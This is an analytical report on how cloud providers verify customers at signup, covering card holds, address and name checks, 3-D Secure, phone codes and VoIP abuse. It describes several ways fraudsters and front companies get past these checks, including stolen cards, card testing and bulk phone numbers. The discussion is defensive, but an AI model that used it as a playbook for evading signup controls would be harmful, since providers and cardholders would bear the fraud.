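# Identity, Payment and Fraud Checks at Cloud Account Signup

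## What happens when someone opens a cloud account

Cloud account signup is how a person or company becomes a customer of a firm that rents out computing over the internet. Large providers include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. During signup, the provider sends a code to an email address or phone, asks a bank whether a card is valid, looks for signs that software is filling in the form, and occasionally asks for a passport or company certificate. Providers run these checks mostly to keep out people who will not pay. Since 2021 the US government has also wanted them to take on the harder job of establishing who their foreign customers are.

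### What the account gives its holder

The core product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage and networking and run software of their choosing on it. They don't have to buy or maintain machines. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, points out that this convenience also causes trouble for investigators, because someone who has attacked others from rented servers can abandon them and quickly move to new ones.

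The account ties all this to somebody. Alibaba Cloud describes it as a billing unit, which receives every charge, and as a security boundary, because by default nothing in one account can access another. One company may run dozens of accounts, though. On AWS, a company with a management account can create more accounts with a single software command, according to AWS's *Getting started with an Amazon Web Services account*, so AWS has to rely on what it learned at the original signup for all of them.

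A new account can do a lot on its first day. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* gives examples that include hosting a public website, running a virtual server with its own public internet address, and publishing a function that anyone online can call. Even accounts on the free plan can use virtual servers, an email-sending service and Bedrock, which gives access to hosted AI models, according to AWS's list of supported services. People who receive traffic from these services see an Amazon address. To find out who sent the traffic, they have to go through Amazon, which knows what it learned at signup and what the account has done since.

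### One AWS signup, from email address to console

A developer who wants a server for a small web application might use the long-standing signup route, which AWS now labels "Sign up for AWS (advanced)".

She types an email address and a name for the account, and AWS sends a code to the address. She enters the code, sets a password of at least eight characters and picks a plan. Then she fills in her contact details and marks the account as personal or business. In the guide to its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS states that both types of account have the same features and functions. On that service, she could log in once she accepted the customer agreement, but she could not use anything until she finished the remaining steps.

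Next, she must enter a valid payment method to continue. AWS says she might then have to confirm her identity, which here means showing that she can be reached at a phone number she provides. AWS texts her a code or, according to an AWS beginners' tutorial, an automated system calls her and she enters a code during the call. She may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Customers with an Indian address have extra steps, including a two-rupee charge that AWS refunds once verification is complete (AWS, 2025).

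She chooses a support plan and submits the form. Activation usually takes a few minutes but can take up to 24 hours. If it is delayed, AWS advises her to check that she finished every step, contact her bank if the payment needs it, and check her email for requests for more information. When the confirmation arrives, she signs in to the console, the web page where customers start and stop servers.

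At this point AWS has checked that she can read email sent to the address she gave, that her card works and, probably, that she can answer her phone. She also typed a name and postal address, but AWS has little evidence for these beyond her word and whatever the card issuer will confirm about the billing address. The published steps don't include comparing her name with an official document.

### The shorter route that AWS added in 2026

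AWS has since made ordinary signup easier. *Updates to your AWS Sign-In experience* (Chowla, 2026) announced on 17 August that the company was gradually introducing new ways to create an account, starting with a limited number of customers. By 24 November, AWS was recommending the new route to most new users on its public signup page.

On this route the customer starts with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. She enters her name, confirms a code that AWS sends to the associated email address, sets a password and gives contact details. AWS then creates her first "project", an AWS account with settings already in place. The documented procedure does not include a phone code, and most new customers do not enter a card. AWS may request a card "in some cases", which it does not specify, and then places a US$1 hold on it for three to five days. Someone who has or has had an AWS account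 may not qualify for the free plan, and in that case must supply payment details and start on the paid plan.

Most newcomers therefore now face the payment check when they upgrade rather than at signup. They must upgrade once their credits run out or six months pass, and can then switch on the full AWS catalogue from a settings page, with no migration or downtime. Part of the contact check has also moved outside AWS. A Google or GitHub login is only as informative as the checks that company made when the user created their account with it.

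The new route also complicates the idea of keeping out bots. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a 24 November post by Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS, who had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, open an AWS account from one prompt. AWS's signup tool gave temporary credentials directly to the agent, which could then deploy software with no further human checkpoint unless the user had built one. The guide to the older route still states that customers cannot create a standalone account through AWS's command line or programming interface. Automated signup used to be a fair sign of abuse, but AWS now invites it, so the behavior still worth detecting is one person or program opening hundreds of accounts.

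### Five things a check might establish

Providers tend to use the words "identity verification" for all of these steps, and that hides how different they are. A signup check can establish up to five separate facts:

1. The customer controls a contact point. A code that goes out to an inbox or a phone and comes back shows that whoever is signing up can read messages there now. It does not show whose inbox or phone it is.
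2. A means of payment works. The card issuer answers that the card is valid and that the provider could charge it. The person typing the number may or may not be the cardholder.
3. The signup is not a repeat or a bot. The provider has some reason to think that this is a new customer and not the fortieth account of an old one.
4. A named legal person stands behind the account. "Legal person" here means anyone the law can hold to a contract, whether a human being or a registered company.
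5. A known person owns or controls that legal person. This matters mainly for companies, but also for an individual who has opened an account on behalf of somebody else.

A provider can establish one of these without the others. A thief with a working stolen card gives the provider a means of payment but no true information about the legal person. The provider's lawyers may know a large company thoroughly even though it pays by invoice and has never entered a card.

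The older AWS signup route checks contact and payment details and makes some attempt to catch repeat signups and bots. For most people, the newer route checks contact details and tries to identify former customers. The published steps for both routes do not include verifying an ordinary customer's legal identity, and they do not mention ownership.

Every large provider prohibits repeat signups for free accounts, but these rules are hard to enforce. Oracle's *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ* allows one free account per person and requires contact and billing details to be accurate and used with consent. Oracle's instructions for new customers also set a limit of one account per email address, which the signup form can readily enforce, but a person can have any number of email addresses. Providers therefore rely on cards, phones and the traits of a customer's device, which are harder to multiply.

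### Who counts as the customer

Describing the legal person and the owner requires more precise terms, most of which come from banking. In an invented example, Ravi, an engineer, opens a cloud account for Kestrel Analytics, a company registered in Singapore. Kestrel Holdings owns all of Kestrel Analytics' shares. Mei Tan owns 80% of Kestrel Holdings, and her brother owns the other 20%.

Identification is recording who the customer claims to be. If Ravi types "Kestrel Analytics" into the signup form and the provider saves it, the provider has identified its customer. Identity verification is testing that claim against evidence. The provider might look up the company's number in the Singapore register, ask Ravi for his passport and ask the company whether Ravi may act for it. Each check answers a different question, so a genuine passport does not show that Ravi may act for Kestrel Analytics.

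Know your customer (KYC) duties, best known from banking, are to identify customers, verify their identities and assess how risky they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal would have required US providers to run a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a narrower written procedure for identifying and verifying foreign customers. The bureau treats the two terms as interchangeable in the proposal. The difference matters because a provider can follow a CIP fully without assessing whether a correctly identified customer is dangerous.

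A company's ultimate parent is the company at the top of its ownership chain, here Kestrel Holdings. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the business, and many rules set the threshold at a 25% stake or substantial control. Mei Tan is a beneficial owner, but her brother, who holds 20%, is one only if he has substantial control by other means, such as the power to appoint the directors.

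People often use "ultimate parent" and "beneficial owner" interchangeably, but they refer to different things. A provider that has traced the chain up to Kestrel Holdings knows the ultimate parent but still has not identified Mei Tan. If the company at the top had thousands of small shareholders, the provider could easily name the ultimate parent but might find nobody who holds 25%.

If Ravi signed up through the older AWS route, AWS would have his email address, the company's card, a phone number and the words "Kestrel Analytics". It would have no record of Kestrel Holdings or Mei Tan.

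### What five large providers ask for

AWS's signup is fairly typical, at least on its older route. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* lists four parts to Azure's signup: "About you", identity verification by phone, identity verification by card, and the agreement. Microsoft refuses VoIP numbers in the phone step and virtual or prepaid cards in the card step. For a free account, Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* requires a phone number, a non-prepaid card and an existing Microsoft or GitHub account.

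Google relies more on payment checks. Google Cloud requires a card or another payment method, places a temporary hold of $0 to $1, and in some countries also has the customer verify a bank account. It creates a payments profile that stores a name, an address and, where the law requires it, a tax number. Oracle asks for an email address, a postal address, a phone number and a card, and makes the company name optional, though it says in a tutorial that "most users" will need a mobile number and a credit card.

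Unlike the other providers, Alibaba Cloud runs two sites with different rules. On the international site, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Step 1*, a customer can open an account with just an email address but must add a phone number and a payment method before buying anything or starting a trial. Identity documents are optional for most users. The main exceptions, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of identity verification, are customers who want servers in mainland China. On the Chinese site, every customer must complete real-name verification before buying or using anything.

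The table shows what each provider asks new self-service customers for, according to its documentation. "Always" means the provider asks every such customer. "Sometimes" means the provider may ask but does not disclose when. "Not listed" means the published steps do not mention the item, though the provider may still ask for it.

| Provider and date of documentation | Email | Phone | Card or other payment | Business or tax details | Identity document |
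|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, new route (Nov 2026) | Always, with a code | No phone code listed | Sometimes; always if the customer does not qualify for the free plan | Not listed | Not listed; "additional verification" sometimes |
| AWS, advanced route (2026) | Always, with a code | Number always; code sometimes | Always | Personal or business, as the customer declares | Not listed; emails sometimes ask for more information; extra verification for some customers in India |
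| Microsoft Azure free account (Aug 2026) | Always, through a Microsoft or GitHub account | Always, with a code | Always; no prepaid cards | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google Cloud free trial (Aug 2026) | Always | Not listed | Always; bank account check in some countries | Name and address always; tax number where the law requires it | Not listed |
| Oracle free tier (July 2026; signup steps Feb 2024) | Always, with a link | Most users | Most users; no prepaid, virtual or single-use cards | Company name optional; personal tax number in Brazil | Not listed |
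| Alibaba Cloud, international site (Apr 2026) | Always | Always, before a trial or purchase | Always, before a trial or purchase | Tax details for enterprise accounts in some countries, such as the UK and Malaysia | Only for certain uses, such as servers in mainland China |
| Alibaba Cloud, Chinese site (Nov 2026) | Not listed | Always, a mainland Chinese number | At purchase, for instance by Alipay or bank transfer | Always for enterprise accounts | Always, before any purchase |

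Nearly all the providers check email, which takes the customer almost no effort. They differ on identity documents, and the difference between Alibaba's two sites is probably the most informative part of the table. The same company runs both sites, with the same engineers and much the same products. Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview* attributes the stricter rules to two Chinese laws, one on telecoms and online fraud and one on network security. Where those laws do not apply, Alibaba makes documents optional for most people. Lack of know-how therefore does not explain why large providers do not verify legal identity at signup.

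Delay is part of the reason. Alibaba estimates that creating an international account takes five minutes, adding billing and security details takes ten, and reviewing an identity document takes about three business days. A developer who wants to try something the same day will not wait that long when a competitor can have her running in 15 minutes.

Identity documents also let a provider count accounts per person or company, which email addresses do not. The Chinese site sets loose limits of six verified accounts per identity card and ten per enterprise. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all restrict free offers to new customers, but their signup documentation does not explain how they recognise previous ones. Leaving this out is reasonable, since a published method would help people evade the rule, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the rule works.

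Some providers describe their checks more candidly than others. Oracle says it asks for a card to "ensure that you are who you say you are". Google lists verifying the customer's identity first among its uses of payment information, and AWS says it uses the phone number to verify identity. Microsoft says only that the phone and card steps validate that account holders are "real people and not bots", which is the most accurate description of the four. A phone code and a card authorization are decent evidence that someone has gone to some trouble and a little expense. They do not check a claimed legal identity against evidence, except to the limited extent that a bank once checked the cardholder and will now confirm a detail or two.

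Microsoft's free-account terms require customers to provide "reasonable documentation" about how they use Azure if Microsoft later asks for it. A customer could fully comply without proving who she is.

The US government reached a similar picture by asking the industry. In September 2021 the Commerce Department invited comments on how IaaS providers verified their customers and what new rules would cost them. It received 21, which the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised in January 2024. According to the summary, US providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, but they normally require an email address and a payment method. The sample is small, and most of the commenters argued that new rules would be a burden. Their opposition probably makes the finding more credible, because a provider trying to fend off regulation has every reason to describe its existing checks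 as thorough. The providers' 2026 documentation supports the finding on email, but the finding on payment is becoming outdated now that AWS lets most newcomers sign up without a card.

### Accounts that begin with a contract

Everything so far concerns self-service signup, where a customer fills in a form and the provider's systems decide whether to accept it. Large customers often talk to a sales team instead, negotiate prices and sign an agreement, and the provider bills them by invoice.

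AWS customers who want an Enterprise Agreement or "net terms" billing, in which AWS sets up payment arrangements for the particular account, can't use the new signup route and have to use the advanced one. The form looks much the same, but a help page from Propeller, a third party, tells customers with invoiced AWS accounts not to enter a card on the payment screen. Instead, they give the new account number to their AWS account manager and wait for confirmation that invoicing is in place before activating their services.

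Oracle's *How Do I Sign Up?* directs customers to the company's sales staff if the website does not support their country, and offers a representative to help with special requirements. On Alibaba's international site, only companies that have passed enterprise verification with a valid business document can apply for a credit limit or sign contracts online.

The provider learns more in these cases because it has more at stake. If it lets a company use servers for a month and pay afterwards, it is lending that company money, so it has reason to run a credit check. Its lawyers will want the exact legal name of the party that signs, in case the provider has to sue. Its salespeople will have met some of the customer's staff and will have a fair idea of what the computing is for, which they could not learn from a card check. A negotiated contract therefore establishes the identity of the legal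 person it names far better than any signup form does.

The provider learns less about who owns the customer. A credit check assesses whether Kestrel Analytics pays its bills, and the company may pay promptly for years without giving the provider a reason to ask about Mei Tan. A contract also doesn't determine who ends up using the account. When an Oracle salesperson places an order for a customer, Oracle sends the customer a welcome email for activating the services, and Oracle notes that anyone who receives a forwarded copy can activate them.

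## Checking the payment card

A self-service customer has no account manager to set up her billing, so the cloud provider checks her card with a bank instead. The bank usually replies within seconds, but the reply contains very little about her. Banks and card networks built this exchange to tell shops whether they could expect to be paid, which only partly overlaps with what cloud providers use it for, checking new customers at signup.

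### The path of a one-dollar hold

AWS places a $1 authorization hold on a new card. In an authorization, the card issuer confirms that the card is valid and that the merchant can charge a given sum. AWS says it also checks whether the card has been reported lost or stolen, and it never collects the dollar. Wasabi, a cloud storage company, does the same and describes its hold as comparable to those of AWS and other leading providers. AWS India instead charges 2 rupees and then refunds them.

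*Card authorization explained*, by the large payment processor Stripe, lists four parties to an authorization: the cardholder, the business, the issuer (the cardholder's bank) and the acquirer (the business's bank). A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. AWS sends the card details to its acquirer, which forwards them over the network to the issuer. The issuer's response returns by the same route.

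Each party to the check sees different information. The issuer knows who the cardholder is and learns that AWS has asked about her card, but not what she plans to run. The network sees the card number, the merchant and the result, and can compare them with traffic at millions of other merchants. The acquirer sees only the traffic from its own merchants. AWS knows what she typed into the signup form and what she does with her account afterwards, but the issuer sends it only a short response code and the results of any extra checks it requested.

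Visa's *Proper Account Verification Message Processing Reminders* (2019) sets out what the issuer should confirm before returning that code when a merchant only wants to check a card: that it issued the account, that the number has a valid check digit (a digit calculated from the others, which catches typing errors), that the account is open, and that the card is not lost or stolen. If the issuer finds no problem, it returns either "approved" or the more accurate "no reason to decline".

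Visa issued the bulletin because some banks and merchants were handling card verification incorrectly. Some issuers approved or declined every verification request without checking anything. When an issuer is unavailable, Visa runs its own basic validation and answers in the issuer's place. A provider that receives an approval therefore can't be sure the cardholder's bank looked at the request.

### Number, expiry date and security code

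Before contacting anyone, the provider can look up the first digits of the card number in a table to find which bank issued the card, usually in which country, and often whether it is credit, debit or prepaid. A Polish card on an account with a Brazilian address might be a sign of fraud, or the customer might be a Pole who lives in Brazil.

The issuer then compares the card number and expiry date with its records. According to WooCommerce's *Why was a charge successful despite an AVS or CVC mismatch?*, these two items are the minimum for approval. The bank or the merchant may choose to ignore any other check.

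The security code is the three or four digits printed on the card, which networks call the CVC, CVV or CVV2. Stripe's *Card verification checks* explains that it works fairly well because businesses may not store the code, so a thief who breaks into a shop's database is unlikely to find it. It doesn't help if the thief has the card, or if the cardholder typed the code into a compromised computer or website.

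Banks weigh many signals and sometimes approve a charge even when the security code or postcode is wrong, according to Stripe's *Charge succeeded despite CVC or ZIP check mismatch*. The merchant can add its own rule to block such charges. A provider that looks only at the approval, and not at the code and postcode results that come with it, has a much weaker check than it probably thinks.

### Billing addresses

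Address verification (AVS) compares the billing address with the issuer's record. According to Verifi's *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ*, the issuer checks only the numbers, typically the house number and the postcode. If a customer lives at 14 High Street but types 14 Station Road with the right postcode, the address will probably match.

An address match shows only that the person paying knows two numbers from the cardholder's address, which also appear on parcels the cardholder receives. *Verify customer addresses*, a guide for merchants updated in August 2025, is therefore too generous in treating a match as an indication that the person is the genuine cardholder.

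The guide lists AVS as available in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Visa support page lists the same three countries and adds that merchants can ignore the result. Ecommpay's *Checking with Address Verification Service* also includes Australia and New Zealand, but describes the check there as optional. Coverage is growing. Visa has required issuers in certain Asia-Pacific countries to support AVS since April 2025, according to *Card Network Certifications 2025* by Marqeta, which runs card programs for other companies. For now, a provider can count on AVS in three countries and can expect patchy results or none in most others. A US provider therefore can't rely on it for most of the foreign customers the US government wants it to identify.

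### Names

Most signup forms ask for the name on the card, but nobody checks it in an ordinary Visa or Mastercard authorization. Stripe's *Cardholder name in payments* says that the name is sent with the transaction, but that a payment can go through with a misspelled name as long as the number, expiry date and security checks pass. American Express is an exception. The payment gateway Cybersource documents AVS result codes, for American Express cards only, that cover the cardholder's name as well as the address.

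Visa and Mastercard now sell name checks as a separate service. With Visa's service, Account Name Inquiry, the merchant submits a first, middle and last name with the card details, and an algorithm compares the name with the one the issuer holds (Visa, 2023). The merchant receives a result for each part of the name and an overall result, but not the name the issuer holds.

Visa has required issuers in the US, Canada and the UK to support account name inquiry since October 2023, according to TabaPay's *Account Name Inquiry FAQ*. Marqeta reports that Visa extended the requirement in April 2025 to all issuers in Latin America and some in Europe and Asia-Pacific. Since June 2025, merchants have been able to use Mastercard's version without a wider check of the account, according to Galileo's *Card Network Mandates*. In *Account Name Inquiry is now available*, Yemi-Otalunji (2025) told merchants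 that issuer support was increasing in all regions.

Merchants can choose whether to use name validation. According to Adyen's *Name validation*, the service works only with zero-value authorizations, so a provider that relies on a $1 hold would have to send a separate request through Adyen. Adyen's *Verify cardholder names with Name Validation* lists a price of 0.10 per supported request, without giving a currency. That is small next to the value of most cloud credits, so cost alone is a poor reason to skip the check.

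A better reason is that the check doesn't cover companies. TabaPay says it does not support business names, business and commercial cards, or non-reloadable prepaid cards with no name attached. It also advises merchants not to hold a "not supported" result against the customer. This is a large gap for cloud providers, whose most valuable customers are businesses.

There is one published measurement of how much name checks help. Visa's *Current builds higher member trust by providing more seamless experiences* (2025) covers a three-month pilot at Current, a US banking app whose customers link outside debit cards to pay money in. Deposits from cards with a full name match had a chargeback rate of 0.0322%, against 0.0743% for cards with no match. (A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it.) So a mismatch roughly doubled the risk, but refusing every deposit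 from a mismatched card would have turned away about 1,350 deposits for each chargeback prevented.

Visa was promoting its own product, and Current had screened out many of the mismatched cards before those deposits. The gap might well be wider among unscreened signups. Even so, a mismatch seems a better reason to review a signup than to refuse it automatically.

### 3-D Secure

In 3-D Secure, the card issuer authenticates the cardholder during an online payment. The merchant sends the issuer details of the payment and the customer's device. The issuer may accept these details without involving the customer, or it may challenge her. AWS's *Managing your payment verifications* describes a challenge in which the customer is redirected to the bank's website, where she might enter a code from a text message, use the bank's app or give a biometric such as a fingerprint. AWS says a bank may require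 this when someone registers a new account.

Since August 2024, Visa has required merchants to send more data with these requests, such as the cardholder's name, IP address and screen size. The requirement doesn't cover "non-payment" requests, which a merchant can use to authenticate a card it is storing but not yet charging, so it may well not apply to a free signup.

How often customers face a challenge depends a lot on where their bank is. AWS attributes the checks on European customers to an EU regulation. It says customers in India may have to enter a one-time password, depending on the bank. In New Zealand, Visa pushed merchants to adopt 3-D Secure. *Visa EMV 3DS (3DS2) mandate for New Zealand* (Ruggles, 2022) told them to enable it by October 2023 or risk fines under Visa's fraud monitoring program.

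3-D Secure is the best card test for catching a thief, because the issuer can ask the cardholder for something that does not appear on the card. But the provider learns only that the issuer was satisfied. If the issuer accepted the request without a challenge, the cardholder may not have done anything.

### What the provider can choose

Visa and merchants disagree about how large the hold should be. Visa has required banks and merchants to support zero-amount checks since 2008, and its 2019 bulletin calls low-value authorizations an incorrect substitute. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* recommends a $1 charge that the merchant immediately cancels, because the charge shows that the card can transact and gets more information from the issuer.

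Neither amount shows whether the customer can pay a real bill. A $200 hold would be a better test, but it would freeze an honest customer's money for days, which hurts most with a debit card, and a customer could still empty the account afterwards. A provider worried about a particular customer does better to take the money in advance. According to Google Cloud's *Add, remove, or update a payment method*, some payment methods require a one-time prepayment before the account becomes active. Google refunds any unused balance when the account closes.

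A provider can also require 3-D Secure for every customer. This stops thieves and usually moves the cost of a fraudulent payment from the merchant to the issuer, but it adds a step that some honest customers will fail or abandon. Marqeta notes that since October 2025 Visa has let issuers dispute authenticated payments from merchants with excessive fraud, so a provider that lets too much fraud through may still have to cover the losses.

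Providers also have to decide which cards to accept. Prepaid cards serve people who have no credit card, including many students, and limit what a customer can lose by forgetting to turn off a server. That limit is a problem for the provider, which bills after the customer has used the service, when the card may be empty. Virtual cards are numbers that a bank generates and links to a customer's main account. Companies like them because they can set a spending limit on each one and cancel it without affecting the others. But if one person can generate many valid numbers, a provider can't use card numbers to count how many people have signed up.

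Mastercard has started to deal with this on the banks' side. Galileo says that since June 2025 issuers have been able to supply the main account number behind a virtual card, which helps with fraud monitoring. The number would help a cloud provider spot repeat signups, but Galileo presents this as a tool for issuers and their processors.

Three large providers have similar rules. The table draws on Google Cloud's guide, a 2024 Google help page, Oracle's free tier policy, and Microsoft's free-account page and *Troubleshoot a declined card*.

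| Provider | Prepaid cards | Virtual cards | Debit cards | Bank payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | No | No | Yes, except in Hong Kong and Brazil | Businesses can arrange to pay by invoice and wire transfer |
| Google Cloud | No | No | Yes, unless the bank demands two-factor authentication | Bank accounts in many countries, after verification |
| Oracle | No | No, and no single-use cards | Only those that function like credit cards, without a PIN | Not listed |

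AWS appears to be less strict about prepaid cards. It says the amount of its $1 hold may vary for prepaid credit cards, which implies that it accepts at least some.

Google rejects debit cards with extra security because it charges customers automatically each month, when they are not at their computers to type in a code. If the bank requires a code for every payment, it will block the charge. The strongest test of who is present at signup can therefore conflict with the provider's need to collect money later.

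Verifying a bank account avoids many of these problems but takes longer. Google won't activate a payments account until the customer verifies a bank account, which can take up to 10 days. In the US, a test deposit takes two to five days, and an instant option is also available. The wait may be acceptable to a company that plans to stay for years.

### How the check goes wrong

A stolen card passes if its owner hasn't noticed the theft. The issuer checks the card against its list of lost and stolen cards, and a card whose details have just leaked isn't on that list yet.

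The provider may not learn for months that a card was stolen. Visa and Mastercard generally give the cardholder's bank 120 days to dispute a payment as fraudulent, and cloud providers bill in arrears. If a thief starts servers on 1 January and the provider charges the card on 3 February, the bank could file a chargeback as late as 3 June, five months after the servers started. A cardholder who reads her statements will complain much sooner, but still after the thief has used the servers. If the thief stays within a free trial, the provider never bills the card, so the cardholder has no charge to dispute and the provider may never learn of the theft.

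Card testing is a different abuse, in which the criminal may not want the computing at all. Visa's *New Zealand to adopt new ecommerce security requirement to counter cybercrime* (2022) describes criminals who use automation to guess and test card numbers, expiry dates and security codes, increasingly through networks of hijacked computers. Any form that reports whether a card works is useful to them, including a signup form that places a $1 hold. The warning sign is a burst of attempts with many declines, which a provider can't see from a single signup. According to Marqeta, Visa now scores online transactions from 00 to 99 for this risk and passes the score to issuers. A score of 00 means that Visa has too little data to judge, so it doesn't show that a transaction is safe.

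Other cards are genuine but fail when the bill arrives. Stripe describes people who sign up for trials with prepaid cards, virtual cards or cards with very low balances, and gives the example of a card that passes a $1 authorization but is declined for a $29 subscription two weeks later. The customer may have planned this or may be short of money, and the two cases look the same at signup.

Card checks also turn away honest customers. Stripe notes that address checks fail for people who mistype their address or have moved without telling their bank. Microsoft tells Azure customers that their name, address and security code must exactly match what is printed on the card, although cards do not normally show an address. In *Revolut Debit Cards not Accepted?*, a post on a Microsoft forum, M (2026) complained that Azure refused a debit card that AWS and Google Cloud accepted. A moderator suggested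 that Azure might not support that type of card, or might not support it in that region. This is only one complaint, but it shows that a refusal can reflect the provider's policy rather than anything about the customer.

Public figures give a rough sense of the scale of card fraud. Visa reported that unauthorised card fraud in New Zealand rose 32% over 12 months, and that scams and card fraud together cost the country NZ$194 million in 2024. Fraud rose even though Visa had made 3-D Secure compulsory for online merchants there, but this doesn't prove that 3-D Secure failed, because fraud may have shifted to overseas sites or to tricking cardholders into approving payments. Visa was also launching a new security plan at the time, which gave it a reason to pick alarming numbers. Neither these figures nor Current's chargeback rates measure fraud at cloud signup, where the thief gets computing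 rather than goods or cash.

### One card, three customers

Joanne Pike, an invented customer, lives in Leeds and has a personal Visa card from a British bank. Somebody uses the card to open a cloud account, and the check results are about as good as they could be. The bank approves a $1 hold, the expiry date and security code are right, the house number and postcode match, the name check returns a full match, and the bank confirms through its app that the cardholder approved the request.

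In one version, Joanne opens the account herself to host a website for her photographs. The provider has the right person and will get paid.

In another, a thief who has Joanne's card details phones her, pretends to work for her bank, and persuades her to tap "approve". The provider has Joanne's name on file, but the thief is using the account. The provider will probably learn this when she disputes the first bill.

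In the last version, Joanne works for a front company set up to hide its owner. He asked her to open the account with her own card, and he pays her back every month. Everything she entered about herself is true. She pays the bills on time, nobody files a chargeback, and after a year the account looks like a model customer's. The payment checks can't uncover the owner because there is nothing wrong with the payments.

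On the day of signup, the provider's record of the card checks is the same in all three cases. Over time, the provider can distinguish the thief from the other two, but the front company also looks better. If the company had given Joanne a business payment card in its own name, the provider would have known even less, because the name check would have returned "not supported".

### Whether the bank's KYC carries over

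A cloud provider may still need to verify a customer's identity even if a bank has already done so. Banks in most countries must verify their customers, so for most working cards a bank holds a checked name, a date of birth and perhaps a copy of a passport. Some payment companies encourage the view that the bank's check is enough. Adyen, for instance, lists KYC compliance among the uses of its name check.

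However, the bank does not share the file with the provider. The provider receives an approval and, if it pays extra, a "match" against a name it already had. More information goes the other way. In the system Marqeta describes, the card program can see both the name it holds and the name the merchant submitted, while the merchant gets a result code.

The bank verified the person who opened the account, who may not be the person using the card. Stripe points out that the name on a card identifies an authorized user, and that the underlying account may legally belong to somebody else. The bank judged the risk of giving the account holder a bank account, and had no reason to consider what she might do with a thousand servers. Visa states that a name match through Account Name Inquiry does not check the name against sanctions or money-laundering lists. Banks do that screening separately, but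 a foreign bank might use only its own country's lists, and the provider could not tell from the approval.

Companies with KYC duties don't seem to treat a card as a substitute for KYC. Current, for example, checked addresses through AVS and still ran its own KYC on its members. AWS in India is an even clearer case, because Indian cybersecurity regulations require it to validate customers' identities. Under AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, new customers must pass the card checks and also submit details from an official document, such as a tax card or certificate of incorporation.

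The card does leave a trail. Its number leads to a bank, and investigators with the right legal order can ask that bank for its file. The file would lead them to Joanne in all three versions of the story. She is the right person in the first, a victim in the second, and in the third an employee who could at least tell them who asked her to open the account. On AWS's newer signup route, even this trail usually begins only when the customer upgrades.

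## Checking the phone number and email address

Whether or not a provider asks for a card, customers have to show that they can be reached, usually by email and often by phone too. The phone check usually adds only a little to the cost of opening accounts in bulk. Vendors charge from a few cents to a few dollars for access to a number that can receive a code, depending mostly on the country.

### What a one-time code proves

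A one-time code sent by text or automated call shows only that whoever is filling in the form can access messages to the phone number at that moment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for such codes in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. A code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. NIST restricts sending codes over the phone network. It advises services to check first for signs that a thief may have taken over the number, such as a recent change of SIM card or a transfer to another carrier. These rules are for logins, where the user has already registered a phone. At signup the provider has no earlier record to compare the number with, so a correct code is even weaker evidence.

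Entering a code sent to a phone also shows only that the customer has access to the number at signup. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs* notes that people who open accounts in bulk need the phone only once. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a 2014 study of Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, found that abusers held a number for less than an hour, compared with about a month for honest users. A second code a few weeks after signup would therefore probably catch more abuse than the first, but it would also lock out some honest customers who had changed numbers.

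Providers don't always treat the phone number as a lasting link to a person. Microsoft does not store the number from this step as the account's contact number. AWS advises businesses to give a company number rather than an employee's. This keeps the account safe when an employee leaves, but it may lead an investigator only to a switchboard.

Mobile operators have started to offer a replacement for codes. *Infobip launches SIM-based number verification for operators* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that checks the SIM card through the mobile network. Because there is no code to pass on, signing up with a phone that someone else is holding should be harder. The provider would still not learn who holds the SIM card.

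### Looking up the number

Before sending a code, the provider can use a lookup service to check the type of number. Twilio's *Phone number identity* lists a lookup that returns the carrier and the line type, which can be mobile, landline, toll-free, fixed internet telephony (VoIP) or non-fixed VoIP. A fixed VoIP number is tied to a physical address, such as an office. People can often get a non-fixed number, which has no such tie, online within minutes, sometimes for free.

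By the winter of 2013–14, free VoIP numbers were so easy to get in bulk that abusers could get about 25 Google accounts for the effort of solving one CAPTCHA. According to Thomas and colleagues, accounts verified with these numbers made up 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January, and the black-market price of a verified account fell by 30–40%. In January, Google blocked the worst of these numbers and let other known VoIP numbers, as well as numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, verify only one account each.

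Account prices then went back up. The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, and only 12% of them had numbers from Bandwidth.com, the most abused carrier, down from 80% before. Their paper, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), calls the link between cheap numbers and cheap accounts a correlation, but account prices moved in the expected direction twice.

The same study shows why providers single out VoIP. Good users made up 41% of registrations on Bandwidth.com, and between 91% and 99% on the next seven most abused carriers. Blocking Bandwidth.com entirely would have turned away about two good users for every three bad ones, while blocking an Indian mobile carrier with 98% good users would have turned away 49 for every bad one. The figures are old, but on them Azure's refusal of all VoIP numbers is crude but defensible. Refusing every number from a country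 with a lot of abuse would be much harder to justify.

A provider can also limit how many accounts one number verifies. Google has such a limit but doesn't publish it. Google's *Verify your account* suggests that people who reach the limit use a friend's or relative's number, so Google probably doesn't treat the number as proof of identity.

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how limiting the number of accounts per phone number affects the cost of each account. If a SIM card costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c* for an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, the cost per account is *K/m* + *c*. At the prices in the Google study, an account costs about 9 cents when a 42-cent SIM card verifies five accounts, and 14.6 cents when a separate code is bought for each account. If the provider allows only three accounts per number,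 the SIM card no longer saves anything. Five accounts per card is a plausible assumption, since 58% of the abusive accounts in Google's data were on numbers that five or more accounts shared.

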